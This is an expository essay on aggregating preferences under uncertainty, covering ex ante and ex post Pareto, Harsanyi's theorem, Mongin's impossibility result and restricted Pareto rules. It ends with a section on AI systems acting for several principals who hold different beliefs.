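# Ex ante and ex post Pareto: aggregating preferences under uncertainty

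## What is the conflict, and how does concern for equality produce it?

Welfare economics compares social arrangements by how well people fare under them. Its most widely shared assumption is the Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. Few people dispute this when everyone knows what each option leads to. But a vaccine programme or a pension reform can turn out in several ways, and people who all favoured it beforehand may no longer agree once they learn who gained and who lost. Economists therefore distinguish an *ex ante* version of the principle, which concerns preferences before the outcome is known, from an *ex post* version, which concerns the outcomes themselves.

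A society may want to respect the preferences people have before they know the outcome, and also to judge the possible outcomes for itself. These aims can conflict either because society cares about equality or because people disagree about how likely the outcomes are. Concern for equality is enough to cause the conflict even when everyone agrees on the probabilities.

### The two principles and the ex post criterion

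A *state* is one complete way the uncertain facts may turn out, such as a coin landing heads. A *prospect* is an option whose outcome depends on the state (much of the literature calls it an "act"). A person's *utility* in an outcome is a number that measures how well off they are in it. The *expected utility* of a prospect for a person is the average of their utilities in its possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities of the states.

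*Ex ante Pareto* is the rule that if everyone prefers one prospect to another before anyone knows the state of the world, society should too. *Ex post Pareto* is the same rule applied to final outcomes. Economists usually add that if everyone is indifferent, society should be too.

Mongin and Pivato point out in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that ex ante Pareto contains ex post Pareto as a special case, since a certain outcome is a prospect with the same result in every state. The two rules therefore do not conflict. But ex ante Pareto can conflict with the *ex post criterion*, under which society first judges the outcome in each state and then weighs the states by its own probabilities. The first step requires much more than unanimity, because most outcomes are good for some people and bad for others, and society has to decide how to trade one against the other.

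Adler and Sanchirico (2006) stress in *Inequality and Uncertainty* that the ex ante and ex post approaches both apply at the moment of choice, when nobody yet knows the state, so the ex post criterion does not involve hindsight despite its name. They suggest that "expected social welfare" would be a better label for the ex post approach, and "expected individual well-being" for the ex ante one.

In one example, Ann and Bob both need a kidney. Each has a utility of 1 with a kidney and 0 without one, and the uncertainty comes from a fair coin toss.

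| Prospect | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) | Expected utility (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the one kidney goes to Ann | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B: the coin decides who gets the one kidney | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| C: two kidneys arrive, or none | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| D: a drug helps both a little, for certain | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) |

Ann and Bob each expect 0.5 from B and 0.4 from D, so both prefer B, and ex ante Pareto ranks it first. Ex post Pareto does not rank the outcomes, because however the coin lands, one person is better off with B and the other with D. A society that dislikes inequality may well judge (0.4, 0.4) better than both (1, 0) and (0, 1). It then ranks B below D in every state, even though Ann and Bob both prefer B.

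### Harsanyi's theorem

There is one kind of society that never runs into this problem. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, assumed that each individual ranks prospects by expected utility, that society does so too, that everyone uses the same probabilities, and that ex ante Pareto holds. From these assumptions it follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, give or take a constant:

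W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

The kidney example shows where the sum comes from. Ann faces the same gamble in B as in C, an even chance of 1 or 0, and so does Bob. Both are indifferent, so society must be indifferent too. Since society goes by expected utility, this means

½W(1, 0) + ½W(0, 1) = ½W(1, 1) + ½W(0, 0)

which rearranges to

W(1, 1) − W(0, 1) = W(1, 0) − W(0, 0).

This means that giving Ann a kidney is worth the same to society whether or not Bob has one, which rules out a dislike of inequality. If Bob's utility is held fixed, again neither Ann nor Bob minds whether Ann gets a coin toss between a utility of 1 and 0 or a certain 0.5, so society's utility has to rise in a straight line with Ann's. Only a weighted sum of their utilities satisfies both conditions.

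With such a sum, the ex ante and ex post methods always agree. Averaging each person's utility over the states and then adding up across people gives the same total as adding up people's utilities in each state and then averaging over the states. This holds only because both methods apply the same probabilities to everyone's utilities. If people hold different beliefs, the two totals can differ, and Philippe Mongin later developed this problem into an impossibility theorem.

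Harsanyi saw the result as a foundation for utilitarianism, the doctrine that society should maximise total well-being. Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem come from choices among gambles. If Ann takes a certain $500 over an even chance of $1,000 or nothing, her choice shows her attitude to risk, but not that a second $500 would do her less good than the first. Mongin and Pivato describe the discussion as inconclusive. It does not affect the table, because the numbers there are assumed to measure how well off each person is, and each person is assumed to rank gambles by the average.

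Many economists have drawn a less optimistic conclusion from the theorem. In *Fair management of social risk*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016) think it is more accurately seen as evidence of a tension between rationality, ex ante Pareto and equity. Their later paper, *Universal social welfare orderings and risk* (2025), explores three ways to resolve it: drop ex ante Pareto, drop expected utility for society, or accept that the utilities people reveal in their choices between gambles are the right measure for comparing people even where there is no risk. Most of the debate about equality has been over the first two.

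### Diamond's coin toss

The case for dropping social expected utility goes back to Peter Diamond's 1967 comment on Harsanyi. Segal's *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections* presents it with the kidney example used here. Under option A, Ann gets the kidney, while under option B, she and Bob toss a coin for it. Utilities sum to 1 in every state under both options, so a utilitarian who counts Ann and Bob equally has no reason to prefer either. Yet B seems fairer, because it gives Bob a chance of getting the kidney.

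Preferring the toss (B) to an outright award to Ann (A) violates the sure-thing principle, the central axiom in Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice under uncertainty. The principle says that if two prospects have the same outcome in some state, that shared outcome should make no difference to their ranking. A and B share the outcome on heads, where Ann gets the kidney. If Bob gets it on heads instead, A becomes a coin toss with the sides swapped, and B becomes an outright award to Bob. The principle then requires anyone who ranks B above A to rank the award to Bob above a coin toss, which nobody who cares about fair chances will accept.

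Diamond concluded that society need not obey expected utility theory. But relaxing the theory a little is not enough to allow a preference for the toss, because that preference also conflicts with a much weaker principle, *statewise dominance*. Under this principle, a prospect is at least as good as another overall if its outcome is at least as good in every state. An impartial society regards (1, 0) and (0, 1) as equally good, so A and B are equally good in each state and, by dominance, equally good overall. To prefer the toss, one has to give up dominance or impartiality, or describe the outcomes differently.

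Harsanyi answered Diamond in 1975 with two arguments. The first was that society should meet the ordinary standards of rationality, but Sen replied that those standards were what was in dispute. Harsanyi's second argument was that Ann and Bob have already been through a "great lottery of life" that settled who would be who, and once that lottery is counted, a second one adds nothing. Mongin and Pivato consider this the deeper reply, but they also think Simon Grant and colleagues answered it well in 2010 by arguing that a lottery over identities and a lottery over outcomes need not obey the same rules.

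The philosopher John Broome instead accepts that the toss is fairer and includes that fairness in the description of the outcomes. Going without a kidney after a fair chance of getting one is a different outcome from going without and never having had a chance. Described this way, B is better than A in each state, so preferring B violates no axiom. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) work through a similar case in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* and note that people value equal chances for different reasons. A lottery is unnecessary if it matters only as a safeguard against favouritism and everyone knows the chooser is impartial, but it still adds something if a chance is itself a good that people can share equally. Broome's approach restores consistency in either case, but somebody still has to decide how much a lost chance is worth.

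Those who accept Diamond's view usually adopt *ex ante egalitarianism*, which first calculates each person's expected utility and then judges how equal those figures are. Suppose they add up the square roots of the expected utilities. Because square roots rise more slowly as the numbers get larger, a gain counts for more when it goes to someone with less expected utility. A scores 1, B scores 1.41 and D scores 1.26. The toss beats the outright award, as Diamond wanted, and B beats D, as Ann and Bob want.

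The same formula gives the certain outcome (0.4, 0.4) a score of 1.26 and gives both (1, 0) and (0, 1) a score of 1. So it ranks B above D even though B is certain to lead to an outcome with a lower score, which is a failure of dominance. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) gives a larger example. Suppose climate change will benefit either the high latitudes or the low ones, at the other's expense, and will make the distribution of well-being much worse in both cases. If each person's chances balance out, ex ante egalitarianism implies that the change is harmless, although disaster is certain by its own ranking of outcomes. Critics have also asked why one should not toss the coin again after it has landed, since that would make the chances equal once more. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal reply that the decision can depend on the past, so that one toss is enough, but the failure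 of dominance is harder to repair.

### Judging the outcomes first

The alternative is to apply the dislike of inequality to what people actually end up with. This method still uses square roots, but it adds them up within each state and then averages over the states. B now scores 1 and D scores 1.26, so D ranks above B even though Ann and Bob both prefer B.

Adler and Sanchirico accept this result. In their example, Janet and John start out equal. One policy gives 900 units of well-being to one of them, with even chances as to which, and another gives 400 to each. Both would pick the first policy because it gives each of them an expected gain of 450. Adler and Sanchirico think a policymaker who cares about equity may still choose the second, because the first is certain to create inequality and only who will get the 900 units is unknown. They also prove that every social welfare function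 that gives some weight to equity, not just the square root, conflicts with ex ante Pareto in some cases if society applies it ex post. In practice, the ex post approach tends to favour spending more on threats like terrorism or pandemics, where everyone runs a small risk and a few people suffer terribly.

The ex post sum goes wrong with C, though an egalitarian may accept its rankings up to this point. C scores 1, the same as B, even though B always leaves one person with everything and the other with nothing, while C treats them alike in every state. Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022), in *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*, associate the complaint that C should rank above B with Broome, as the counterpart to Diamond's complaint that B should rank above A. The ranking of D above C, by 1.26 to 1, is worse still, because Ann and Bob both prefer C, and C never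 creates any inequality that could justify overruling them. The square root here only makes society more cautious about risk than either of them is.

Peter Hammond and Broome have proposed a different ex post view, which keeps the plain sum of utilities but changes what they measure. Each person's utility measures what their situation contributes to the good of society, including any concern for distribution. Somebody might hold, for instance, that going without a kidney is worse for Bob when Ann has one than when nobody has. Bob's utility in that outcome could then be −0.2 rather than 0, as could Ann's when she loses, and C would rank above B. This approach is more flexible than adding square roots, which adjusts each person's utility in one fixed way regardless of how the other person is doing, but it is also vaguer. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015), in *Social rationality, separability,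 and equity under uncertainty*, admire its elegance but object that neither Hammond nor Broome explored in detail how to give priority to the worst-off, or how far the result would depart from people's own preferences.

### The equally distributed equivalent

Fleurbaey's paper, which the *Journal of Political Economy* published in its final form in 2010, offers an explicit formula. For each state, find the utility level that would be just as good for society if everyone had it. This is the *equally distributed equivalent* of the outcome. Then take the expectation of those levels. With square roots and two people the equivalent is

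e(u₁, u₂) = ((√u₁ + √u₂) / 2)²

For (1, 0) the average of the square roots is 0.5, and its square is 0.25. In other words, a society with this much dislike of inequality finds one kidney between two people no better than 0.25 each. When both people have the same utility, the square cancels the square root and the formula returns that utility unchanged. Here are all four prospects under each method:

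| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sum of utilities (utilitarian) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Sum of square roots of expected utilities (ex ante egalitarian) | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.26 |
| Expected sum of square roots (ex post egalitarian) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Expected equally distributed equivalent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Fleurbaey's method ranks C above D, as Ann and Bob do, but it also ranks D above B, although both prefer B. It follows unanimous preferences when people share the same fate and overrides them when the gamble is certain to produce a winner and a loser.

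The formula follows from three fairly modest assumptions: dominance, the Pareto principle for certain outcomes, and the Pareto principle for prospects in which everyone is equal in every state. Replacing the distribution in each state of any prospect with its equal equivalent gives a new prospect that, by dominance, is as good as the original. Everyone is equal in every state of the new prospect, so the restricted Pareto principle applies, and society must evaluate the prospect by the expected utility that everyone shares.

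Fleurbaey argues that unanimity should count for less in B than in C. Ann and Bob agree on B only because neither knows who will win. Society already knows that one of them will end up with 1 and the other with 0, which is all it needs to know. Learning who wins would not change an impartial judgement, but it would end the agreement, since the loser would rather have had D. Economists normally give informed preferences precedence over uninformed ones, and Fleurbaey sees no reason to make an exception here.

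Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve turn the argument into a principle. If you know that with full information you would rightly rank two options a certain way, whatever that information turned out to be, you should rank them that way now. In their example, two ten-year-old boys, Adam and Bill, are about to go blind, and a stranger called Teresa can make one of two medicines. The first leaves both boys with a considerable impairment, a utility of 0.8 each. The second restores one boy's sight completely (1) and leaves the other severely impaired (0.65), and each boy is equally likely to be the one cured. The second medicine is better for each boy in expectation, 0.825 against 0.8. But Teresa cares about the worse-off boy, so if she knew which boy would lose from the second medicine, she would choose the first, whichever boy it was, and the principle therefore implies that she should choose the first now.

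The principle does not apply to the choice between C and D. With full information, everyone would choose C on heads and D on tails, so nobody can tell beforehand which one a fully informed person would choose. The case for following Ann and Bob's shared preference therefore still holds.

The argument depends on the premise that Teresa is right to prefer 0.8 for each person to a certain 1 for one and 0.65 for the other. A utilitarian rejects this premise, because the second option has the higher total (1.65 rather than 1.6). For anyone who accepts it, the argument seems hard to resist, at least when the chooser is a benevolent stranger. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve grant that an agent whom each person has charged with looking after their expected interests may have good reason to do what both want. Their real-life case falls between these two. In 2009 a US task force decided against routine mammograms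 for women in their forties because the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits, although screening would have saved some of them from an early death. Doctors act as agents for their patients, but Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that the members of a public task force are also responsible for how health is distributed, and so should not decide against screening only because doing so has a small expected benefit for each woman.

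### What the formula leaves out

Fleurbaey's method gives A and B the same score, 0.25, so Diamond's complaint applies again. Fleurbaey responds by assuming that the utilities contain everything relevant about a person's situation, including whether they had a fair chance. He leaves the question of how utilities should account for a fair chance to later work.

The other problem is that the ranking of two options can depend on the utility of someone the choice doesn't affect. Suppose Ann must choose between a certain 0.4 and an even chance of 1 or 0, while nothing happens to Bob. The formula favours the gamble, by 0.125 to 0.1, if Bob's utility is 0, but the certain 0.4, by 0.666 to 0.625, if his utility is 1. The dead are also unaffected by our choices, and it would be odd if a decision about future risks depended on how well past generations lived. Fleurbaey takes the problem seriously,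 partly because the obvious remedy is so drastic. It would require society to respect unanimity also whenever a subgroup shares a risk equally and everyone else is unaffected. Together with dominance, this requirement leads back to a weighted sum of expected utilities, which removes the concern for equality.

Fleurbaey and colleagues (2015) try to account for fair chances explicitly by letting the judgement of an outcome depend on what could have happened as well as on what did. In one version, each person's figure in a state is a weighted average of their actual utility and their expected utility. With equal weights, the loser of the toss in B counts as 0.25 and the winner as 0.75, while in A, where the outcome was certain, the figures stay at 0 and 1. The figures are now more equal under the toss than under the outright award, so a society that dislikes inequality will prefer the toss.

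Fleurbaey and colleagues then ask which criteria of this broader kind also prevent unaffected people from influencing the result. Only a simple sum over people and states meets the strict version of this requirement, and if that sum also respects individual preferences when everyone is equal, it ignores inequality in final outcomes. A looser requirement allows an exponential formula that is sensitive to inequality in both chances and outcomes. But this formula lets unaffected people influence some choices, and the version that respects people's own attitudes to risk when there is no inequality is only defined for utilities above a certain floor. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe their results as negative overall.

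In work still in progress, Bardier and colleagues have since tried a more direct repair, which scales down the equally distributed equivalent when people's expectations are unequal. If the 1s and 0s stand for amounts of a resource, and the formula uses square roots throughout, the toss stays at 0.25 and the outright award drops to about 0.243, so the toss ranks slightly higher, as Diamond wanted. But their conditions still allow very large families of formulas, and they have not yet found fairness principles strong enough to narrow them down.

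## What happens when people hold different beliefs?

So far we have assumed that people agree on the probabilities, and the conflict has come from concern for equality. In most public decisions, people don't agree on the probabilities. As Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) remark in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, everyone wants peace and prosperity, but people have very different views about how to get them. These differences bring ex ante Pareto into conflict with the ex post criterion even if society simply adds up utilities, with no concern for equality.

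### Two different optima

*Social decision under uncertainty and responsibility for beliefs* (Hayashi and Lombardi, 2016) gives the example of Amy, who expects sun, and Bob, who expects rain. Suppose they will have an income of 100 to divide between them whatever the weather. Amy gives sun a probability of 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.2. Each person's utility is the logarithm of their income, so doubling an income always adds the same amount of utility.

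Society maximises the sum of Amy's and Bob's expected utilities, each calculated with that person's own probabilities, by promising Amy 80 and Bob 20 if the sun shines, and the reverse if it rains. Both prefer this to an equal split, because each gets the larger share in the weather they expect. But a society that first adds up their utilities in each kind of weather will choose 50 each, however likely it thinks rain is, because an equal split gives the highest total utility in both. If Amy and Bob agreed on the probabilities, both methods would recommend the equal split.

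The economist Peter Hammond analysed this gap between ex ante and ex post optimality in the early 1980s and sided with the ex post criterion. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, an essay written in 1997, explains the reasoning of Hammond and those who followed him. They want society to be as rational as its members, which for them means obeying Savage's axioms and maximising expected utility. This requires a single set of probabilities, which people who disagree cannot supply, so they have society use its own and take from individuals only their utilities in each final outcome. Where everyone already shares the same probabilities, Hammond's school accepts ex ante Pareto. Mongin objects that they hardly explain where society's probabilities should come from, beyond advising it to use all relevant information.

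### Mongin's theorem

In 1995 Mongin proved that the problem is general. Suppose that society and every individual obey Savage's axioms, so each has a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome. Suppose also that individuals' beliefs and tastes are sufficiently diverse. If society strictly prefers one option to another whenever everyone does (weak Pareto), it must take either its probabilities or its utilities from one person, who is to that extent a dictator. Strong Pareto, which also covers cases where some people are indifferent, leads to a contradiction. Baccelli and Pivato (2020), in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, consider this his most celebrated result on the subject, partly because economists routinely use ex ante Pareto to assess institutions such as financial markets.

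In a simple example of the problem, there are two outcomes, c and c′. Person 1 values c at 1 and c′ at 0, and Person 2 does the opposite. Prospect a yields c if event E occurs and c′ otherwise, while prospect b does the reverse. Person 1 gives E a probability of 0.8, and Person 2 gives it 0.3.

| Prospect | Utilities if E occurs (1, 2) | Utilities otherwise (1, 2) | Person 1's expected utility | Person 2's expected utility |
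|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| b | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Both prefer a. But if society weights them equally, total utility is 1 in every state under either prospect, so society is indifferent whatever it believes about E. It can prefer a only by giving one person more weight and agreeing with that person about whether E is more likely than not.

Adding bets that affect only one person shows why society ends up with a dictator. Society's utility is a weighted sum, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose Person 1, who gives E a probability of 0.8, can take a bet that wins 1 unit of utility if E occurs and loses 4 otherwise. Person 1 is indifferent to the bet and Person 2 is unaffected, so society must be indifferent too. (Weak Pareto applies only to strict preferences, but adding a sure gain for both people, however small, makes their preference strict.) If Person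 1's utility has any weight, society must therefore also give E a probability of 0.8. Person 2, who gives E a probability of 0.3, is indifferent to a bet that wins 7 if E occurs and loses 3 otherwise. If Person 2's utility has any weight, society must give E a probability of 0.3. Society cannot hold both probabilities, so at least one person must have zero weight. Strong Pareto rules this out because it requires society to prefer any change that benefits one person and leaves the other no worse off. Weak Pareto allows it, which makes the other person a dictator.

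Mongin shows that if two people's probabilities differ at all, and they have opposite tastes over even one pair of outcomes, there are infinitely many cases like a and b. The proof relies on Savage's axioms, which allow one to divide events as finely as one likes.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Most writers respond to the theorem by giving up ex ante Pareto, because they think society must be rational. Mongin thought there was a more direct argument against the principle. He imagines a bridge between a poor country, L, and its rich and fast-growing neighbour, T. One group in L supports the bridge because they expect it to bring in so many goods, people and technologies that a way of life they consider backward will disappear. The other group loves that way of life, and supports the bridge because they expect little traffic and some extra convenience. An international organisation will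 pay for the bridge if the people of L agree, and they do.

Mongin holds that this agreement gives the organisation no reason to build the bridge. Society needs reasons for its ranking, and a preference alone isn't a reason. For example, a taste for reading over gymnastics does not show that libraries deserve more money. Under the Pareto principle, society can draw only on what individuals prefer and why. When their reasons contradict each other, the principle provides no way to decide between them. The bridge may still be a good idea, but to find out, society would have to judge for itself how much traffic there will be and whether that traffic would be welcome. Mongin calls agreement of this kind, where differences in belief and in taste cancel out, *spurious unanimity*.

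Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler give a starker example, in which two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. By his own estimate, each man gets an expected utility of at least 0.1 from the duel. But their total utility falls from 0 to −4 whoever wins, and no shared belief about who will win could make the duel attractive to both.

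It is less clear that the argument applies where there is no uncertainty, though Mongin thinks it does. In a second version of the bridge story, everybody knows that the bridge will both destroy the old way of life and make the poor better off. Cynics want only the first effect and sentimentalists only the second, but each group thinks the bridge worthwhile on balance. Mongin again denies that society must follow their agreement. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, limit the argument to differences in belief. They compare two mathematically identical trades. In one, Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, so they swap. In the other, Ann and Bill bet a dollar each on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, because she thinks the chance is two thirds and he thinks it is one third. Ann and Bill cannot both be right, whereas tastes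 cannot be mistaken. Limiting the argument in this way seems better, since Alice and Bob will both still be glad of their swap next year, while either Ann or Bill will be a dollar poorer.

### The case for deference

An opposing view is that people are entitled to judge their own risks. If Amy is responsible for her beliefs, a society that replaces them with its own is treating her like a child. Hayashi and Lombardi would have society follow a unanimous preference when each person would gain according to the probabilities of every member of the group. They consider it arguably too paternalistic to override preferences that pass this demanding test.

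Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse object on more theoretical grounds that no outcome is final, because surviving a duel or opening a bridge is itself a gamble on what happens next. What the ex post school treats as preferences over outcomes are therefore preferences over further prospects, and if disagreement about probabilities discredits ex ante Pareto, it discredits the ex post version too. Mongin found this criticism powerful, but it counts more against Hammond's halfway position than in favour of respecting spurious agreement.

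Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, work out what full deference would involve. Society would form no probabilities of its own about disputed matters, and once a state has occurred, it would weight each person's utility in proportion to the probability that person gave that state. This is why Amy gets 80 when the sun shines. One could defend this as a reward for good forecasting, but one could also say that bad forecasters will have prepared poorly and need more help, or that luck in forecasting should have no bearing on justice.

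Deferring to people is easier to accept when two adults bet their own money than when an outside body has to build something for a whole country. Even for the duel, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler argue only that society should not use the gentlemen's agreement to justify it, not that society should prevent it. Society can therefore leave people free to take risks without counting every risk they agree on as a social improvement.

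### Three ways to restrict the principle

The natural remedy for spurious unanimity is to apply ex ante Pareto only to agreements that are not spurious. In their 2004 paper, Gilboa and colleagues apply it only to prospects whose outcomes have probabilities that everyone agrees on. In the example above, a and b depend on E, and people disagree about E's probability, so society can ignore the shared preference for a. Harsanyi's theorem still applies to the remaining prospects, so society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities.

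The restricted rule also constrains society's beliefs. Suppose everyone gives some event a probability of one half. Then everyone is indifferent between winning a prize if the event occurs and winning the same prize if it doesn't. Society must therefore be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of one half. Gilboa and colleagues build on this to prove that society's probability for any event is a weighted combination of the individual ones. With equal weights, society would give E a probability of 0.55.

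The theorem alone does not guarantee that all the weights are positive, so ruling out a dictator requires further conditions. It also relies on a rich set of events whose probabilities everyone agrees on, and Hayashi and Lombardi point out that no such events may exist when the number of states is finite. Another problem is that when everyone receives the same new evidence, averaging their updated beliefs generally gives a different result from updating the average.

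The *no-betting rule* of Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler is more permissive about disagreement. Under this rule, society should accept a unanimous preference if a single set of probabilities would justify it for everyone affected, even if nobody holds those probabilities. The oil bet fails because Ann needs a probability above one half and Bill needs one below it. The choice of a over b and the duel fail for the same reason. But suppose Agnes has an idea for a company that will net $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She puts the chance of success at 0.9. Barry puts it at only 0.3, but is willing to supply the million in return for half the profit. The deal passes despite their wide disagreement, because any shared probability above one in six would justify it for both of them. To apply this test, a regulator would need to know only the parties' utilities, not their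 beliefs.

This rule only sorts unanimous preferences into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so a government cannot use it to choose between two policies when people's preferences conflict. Adding a state that everyone considers impossible can also change its result. Abigail and Bart each have 2 units of income and can put them into a venture that pays her 3 and him nothing in one state, and the reverse in another. Each is certain that the state favouring them will occur. The rule rejects the venture as a bet. Now add a third state, which both consider impossible, where the venture pays them 4 each. If all three states were equally likely, each would expect about 2.33, so the rule accepts the venture. Markus Brunnermeier and colleagues avoid this by considering only probabilities that lie between the ones people actually hold. Gilboa and colleagues reply that when two people disagree, at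 least one is wrong, and perhaps both are.

Mongin and Pivato restrict Pareto further. They separate objective uncertainty, like a coin toss, on which everyone has the same probabilities, from subjective uncertainty, like the traffic on the bridge, on which people may differ. Society must follow unanimous preferences only about objective risks, with the subjective facts held fixed. Society's utility is again a weighted sum, but its probabilities on subjective matters need have no connection with anyone's. Oddly, society could hold one belief about the traffic even if all the individuals shared another. On their assumptions, an ex post view can go no further towards ex ante Pareto, because requiring Pareto for subjective risks as well would force everyone to share the same beliefs.

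### When agreement on probabilities misleads

Society can ignore a belief that everyone shares, and Mongin's urn example shows why it sometimes should. One in ten balls in an urn is white, and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Let E be the event that both balls are the same colour. Someone who draws a white ball gives E a probability of only 0.1, because the other person probably drew a black one. Someone who draws a black ball gives it 0.9.

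Now suppose both people report 0.1. Any average of their probabilities is then also 0.1. But an observer who knows how the experiment works can infer that both drew white, which makes E certain. If the two heard each other's reports, they would change their minds too.

Mongin and Pivato call this situation *complementary ignorance*, because each person lacks what the other knows. It is a serious problem for the rule that limits Pareto to shared beliefs. If both people would win a prize, they both prefer to bet against E. Since they also agree on E's probability, the rule requires society to make the bet, even though E is certain. The no-betting rule fails here too, since both would favor the bet at a shared probability of 0.1. One might reply that such rules concern only priors, the probabilities people hold before they make any private observations. Mongin and Pivato answer that what counts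 as a prior is partly a matter of convention, because the beliefs people bring to a public decision nearly always reflect something they learned earlier.

Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, look for risks on which private information cannot create false agreement. Their idea goes back to Henri Poincaré's explanation of why people with different views about the physics of a roulette wheel still give nearly the same probabilities to red and black. Suppose people disagree about a quantity between 0 and 1, but each person's beliefs are spread smoothly over that range. They may differ greatly on whether it exceeds one half, but they will differ much less on whether its fifth decimal digit is even, and less still for the tenth. As the digits go further out, everyone's probability of an even digit approaches one half. Learning that the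 quantity lies in a particular interval does not change that limit.

Pivato and Tchouante apply Pareto only to preferences that hold in the limit of such a sequence, and require only that society not have the opposite preference. This is enough to make society's utility a weighted sum of individual utilities, but it doesn't constrain society's beliefs. They argue that weighing people's interests should be kept separate from forming beliefs, because the first is an ethical question and the second depends on evidence.

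They offer a separate principle for beliefs, which applies when there are only two possible outcomes and everyone agrees which is better. Under this principle, if each person has a single set of probabilities, society's probabilities must be a weighted average of theirs. But the bet on the urn meets these conditions, so the second principle brings back the old problem. Society can adopt the first principle without the second, but then it has no rule for forming its beliefs.

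### People who withhold judgement

Except for those of Pivato and Tchouante, these results all assume that people can put a definite probability on every event. Many people cannot, and vaguer beliefs might conflict less. In Truman Bewley's model, a person has a set of plausible priors and judges one prospect at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior in the set. If neither prospect meets this condition, the person withholds judgement. Eric Danan and colleagues found in 2016 that if society is allowed to withhold judgement too, it can satisfy ex ante Pareto and give everybody some weight, provided that at least one prior is plausible to everybody.

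Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, considers people who regard some priors as more plausible than others. Society then has to ignore somebody's preferences, even if people's views are very similar, unless there is a prior that everyone considers the most plausible.

Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, show that problems can arise even when everyone has the same set of priors. They start from the idea that withheld judgement carries information, which ordinary Pareto ignores. They add the principle that if nobody judges one prospect at least as good as another, society should not either.

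In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare the status quo, which gives each of them 0 for certain, with a reform. In state A the reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70, and in state B it does the reverse. Both consider any probability of state A from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible. The reform's expected utilities are:

| Probability of state A | Ann | Bob | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −50 | 10 | −20 |
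| 0.5 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| 0.8 | 10 | −50 | −20 |

Neither Ann nor Bob judges the status quo at least as good as the reform, because the reform is better for Ann at 0.8 and for Bob at 0.2. The new principle therefore forbids society to judge the status quo at least as good. Yet the reform lowers their average utility by 20 at every probability, so a society that weights them equally should judge the status quo better. This is spurious unanimity again, because Ann and Bob share a set of priors but each relies on a different part of it. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, when tastes are diverse enough, a society that obeys this principle can give weight to more than one person only if everyone given weight holds the same single prior.

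The principle causes no such problem when the probabilities are known and people are unsure only of their own tastes. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) allow both individuals and society to have several utility functions. They find that for every combination of one utility function from each individual, society's set must include some weighted sum of them. This does not require anyone to be a dictator.

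When beliefs are uncertain, they propose in the 2025 paper to apply the principle only where tastes don't conflict. Suppose the reform now gives both politicians 30 in state A and −70 in state B, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of state A is at least 0.7. Ann considers 0.6 to 0.8 plausible and Bob 0.2 to 0.3. Neither can judge the reform at least as good as the status quo, Bob because all his priors are too low and Ann because some of hers are. A society that kept only Ann's most optimistic prior, 0.8, would endorse the reform and so violate the principle. To prevent this, society must keep at least one weighted average of every combination of individual priors. Since Ann might be right at 0.6 and Bob at 0.3, its set must include some probability between those two.

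## How should an AI act for principals who believe different things?

An AI system that works for several people faces the same choice as society. A couple may share a household robot, or two governments may build one powerful system together instead of two rival ones. Each partner or government is a *principal*, a person or body on whose behalf the system acts. Before switching the system on, the principals have to agree on a *policy*, a rule that specifies what it does after each possible history of observations and actions.

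Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what such a policy must look like when the principals hold different beliefs. He then developed the result with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell 2017). They describe each principal by a utility function and a prior over how the world works and what the system will observe. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another, with each principal judging by their own beliefs. This ex ante standard requires the system, over time, to give more weight to the interests of whichever principal better predicted what it would observe.

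### A bet on a cake

Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon find a cake and decide who gets it. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green. They know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

Suppose Alice is 90% sure that a cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. Half the cake is worth 20 to each of them, and the whole cake is worth 30. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy. Critch and Russell compare it to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The year may make no difference to anything else the two people do, but whoever holds the stakes uses it to decide which of them to pay.

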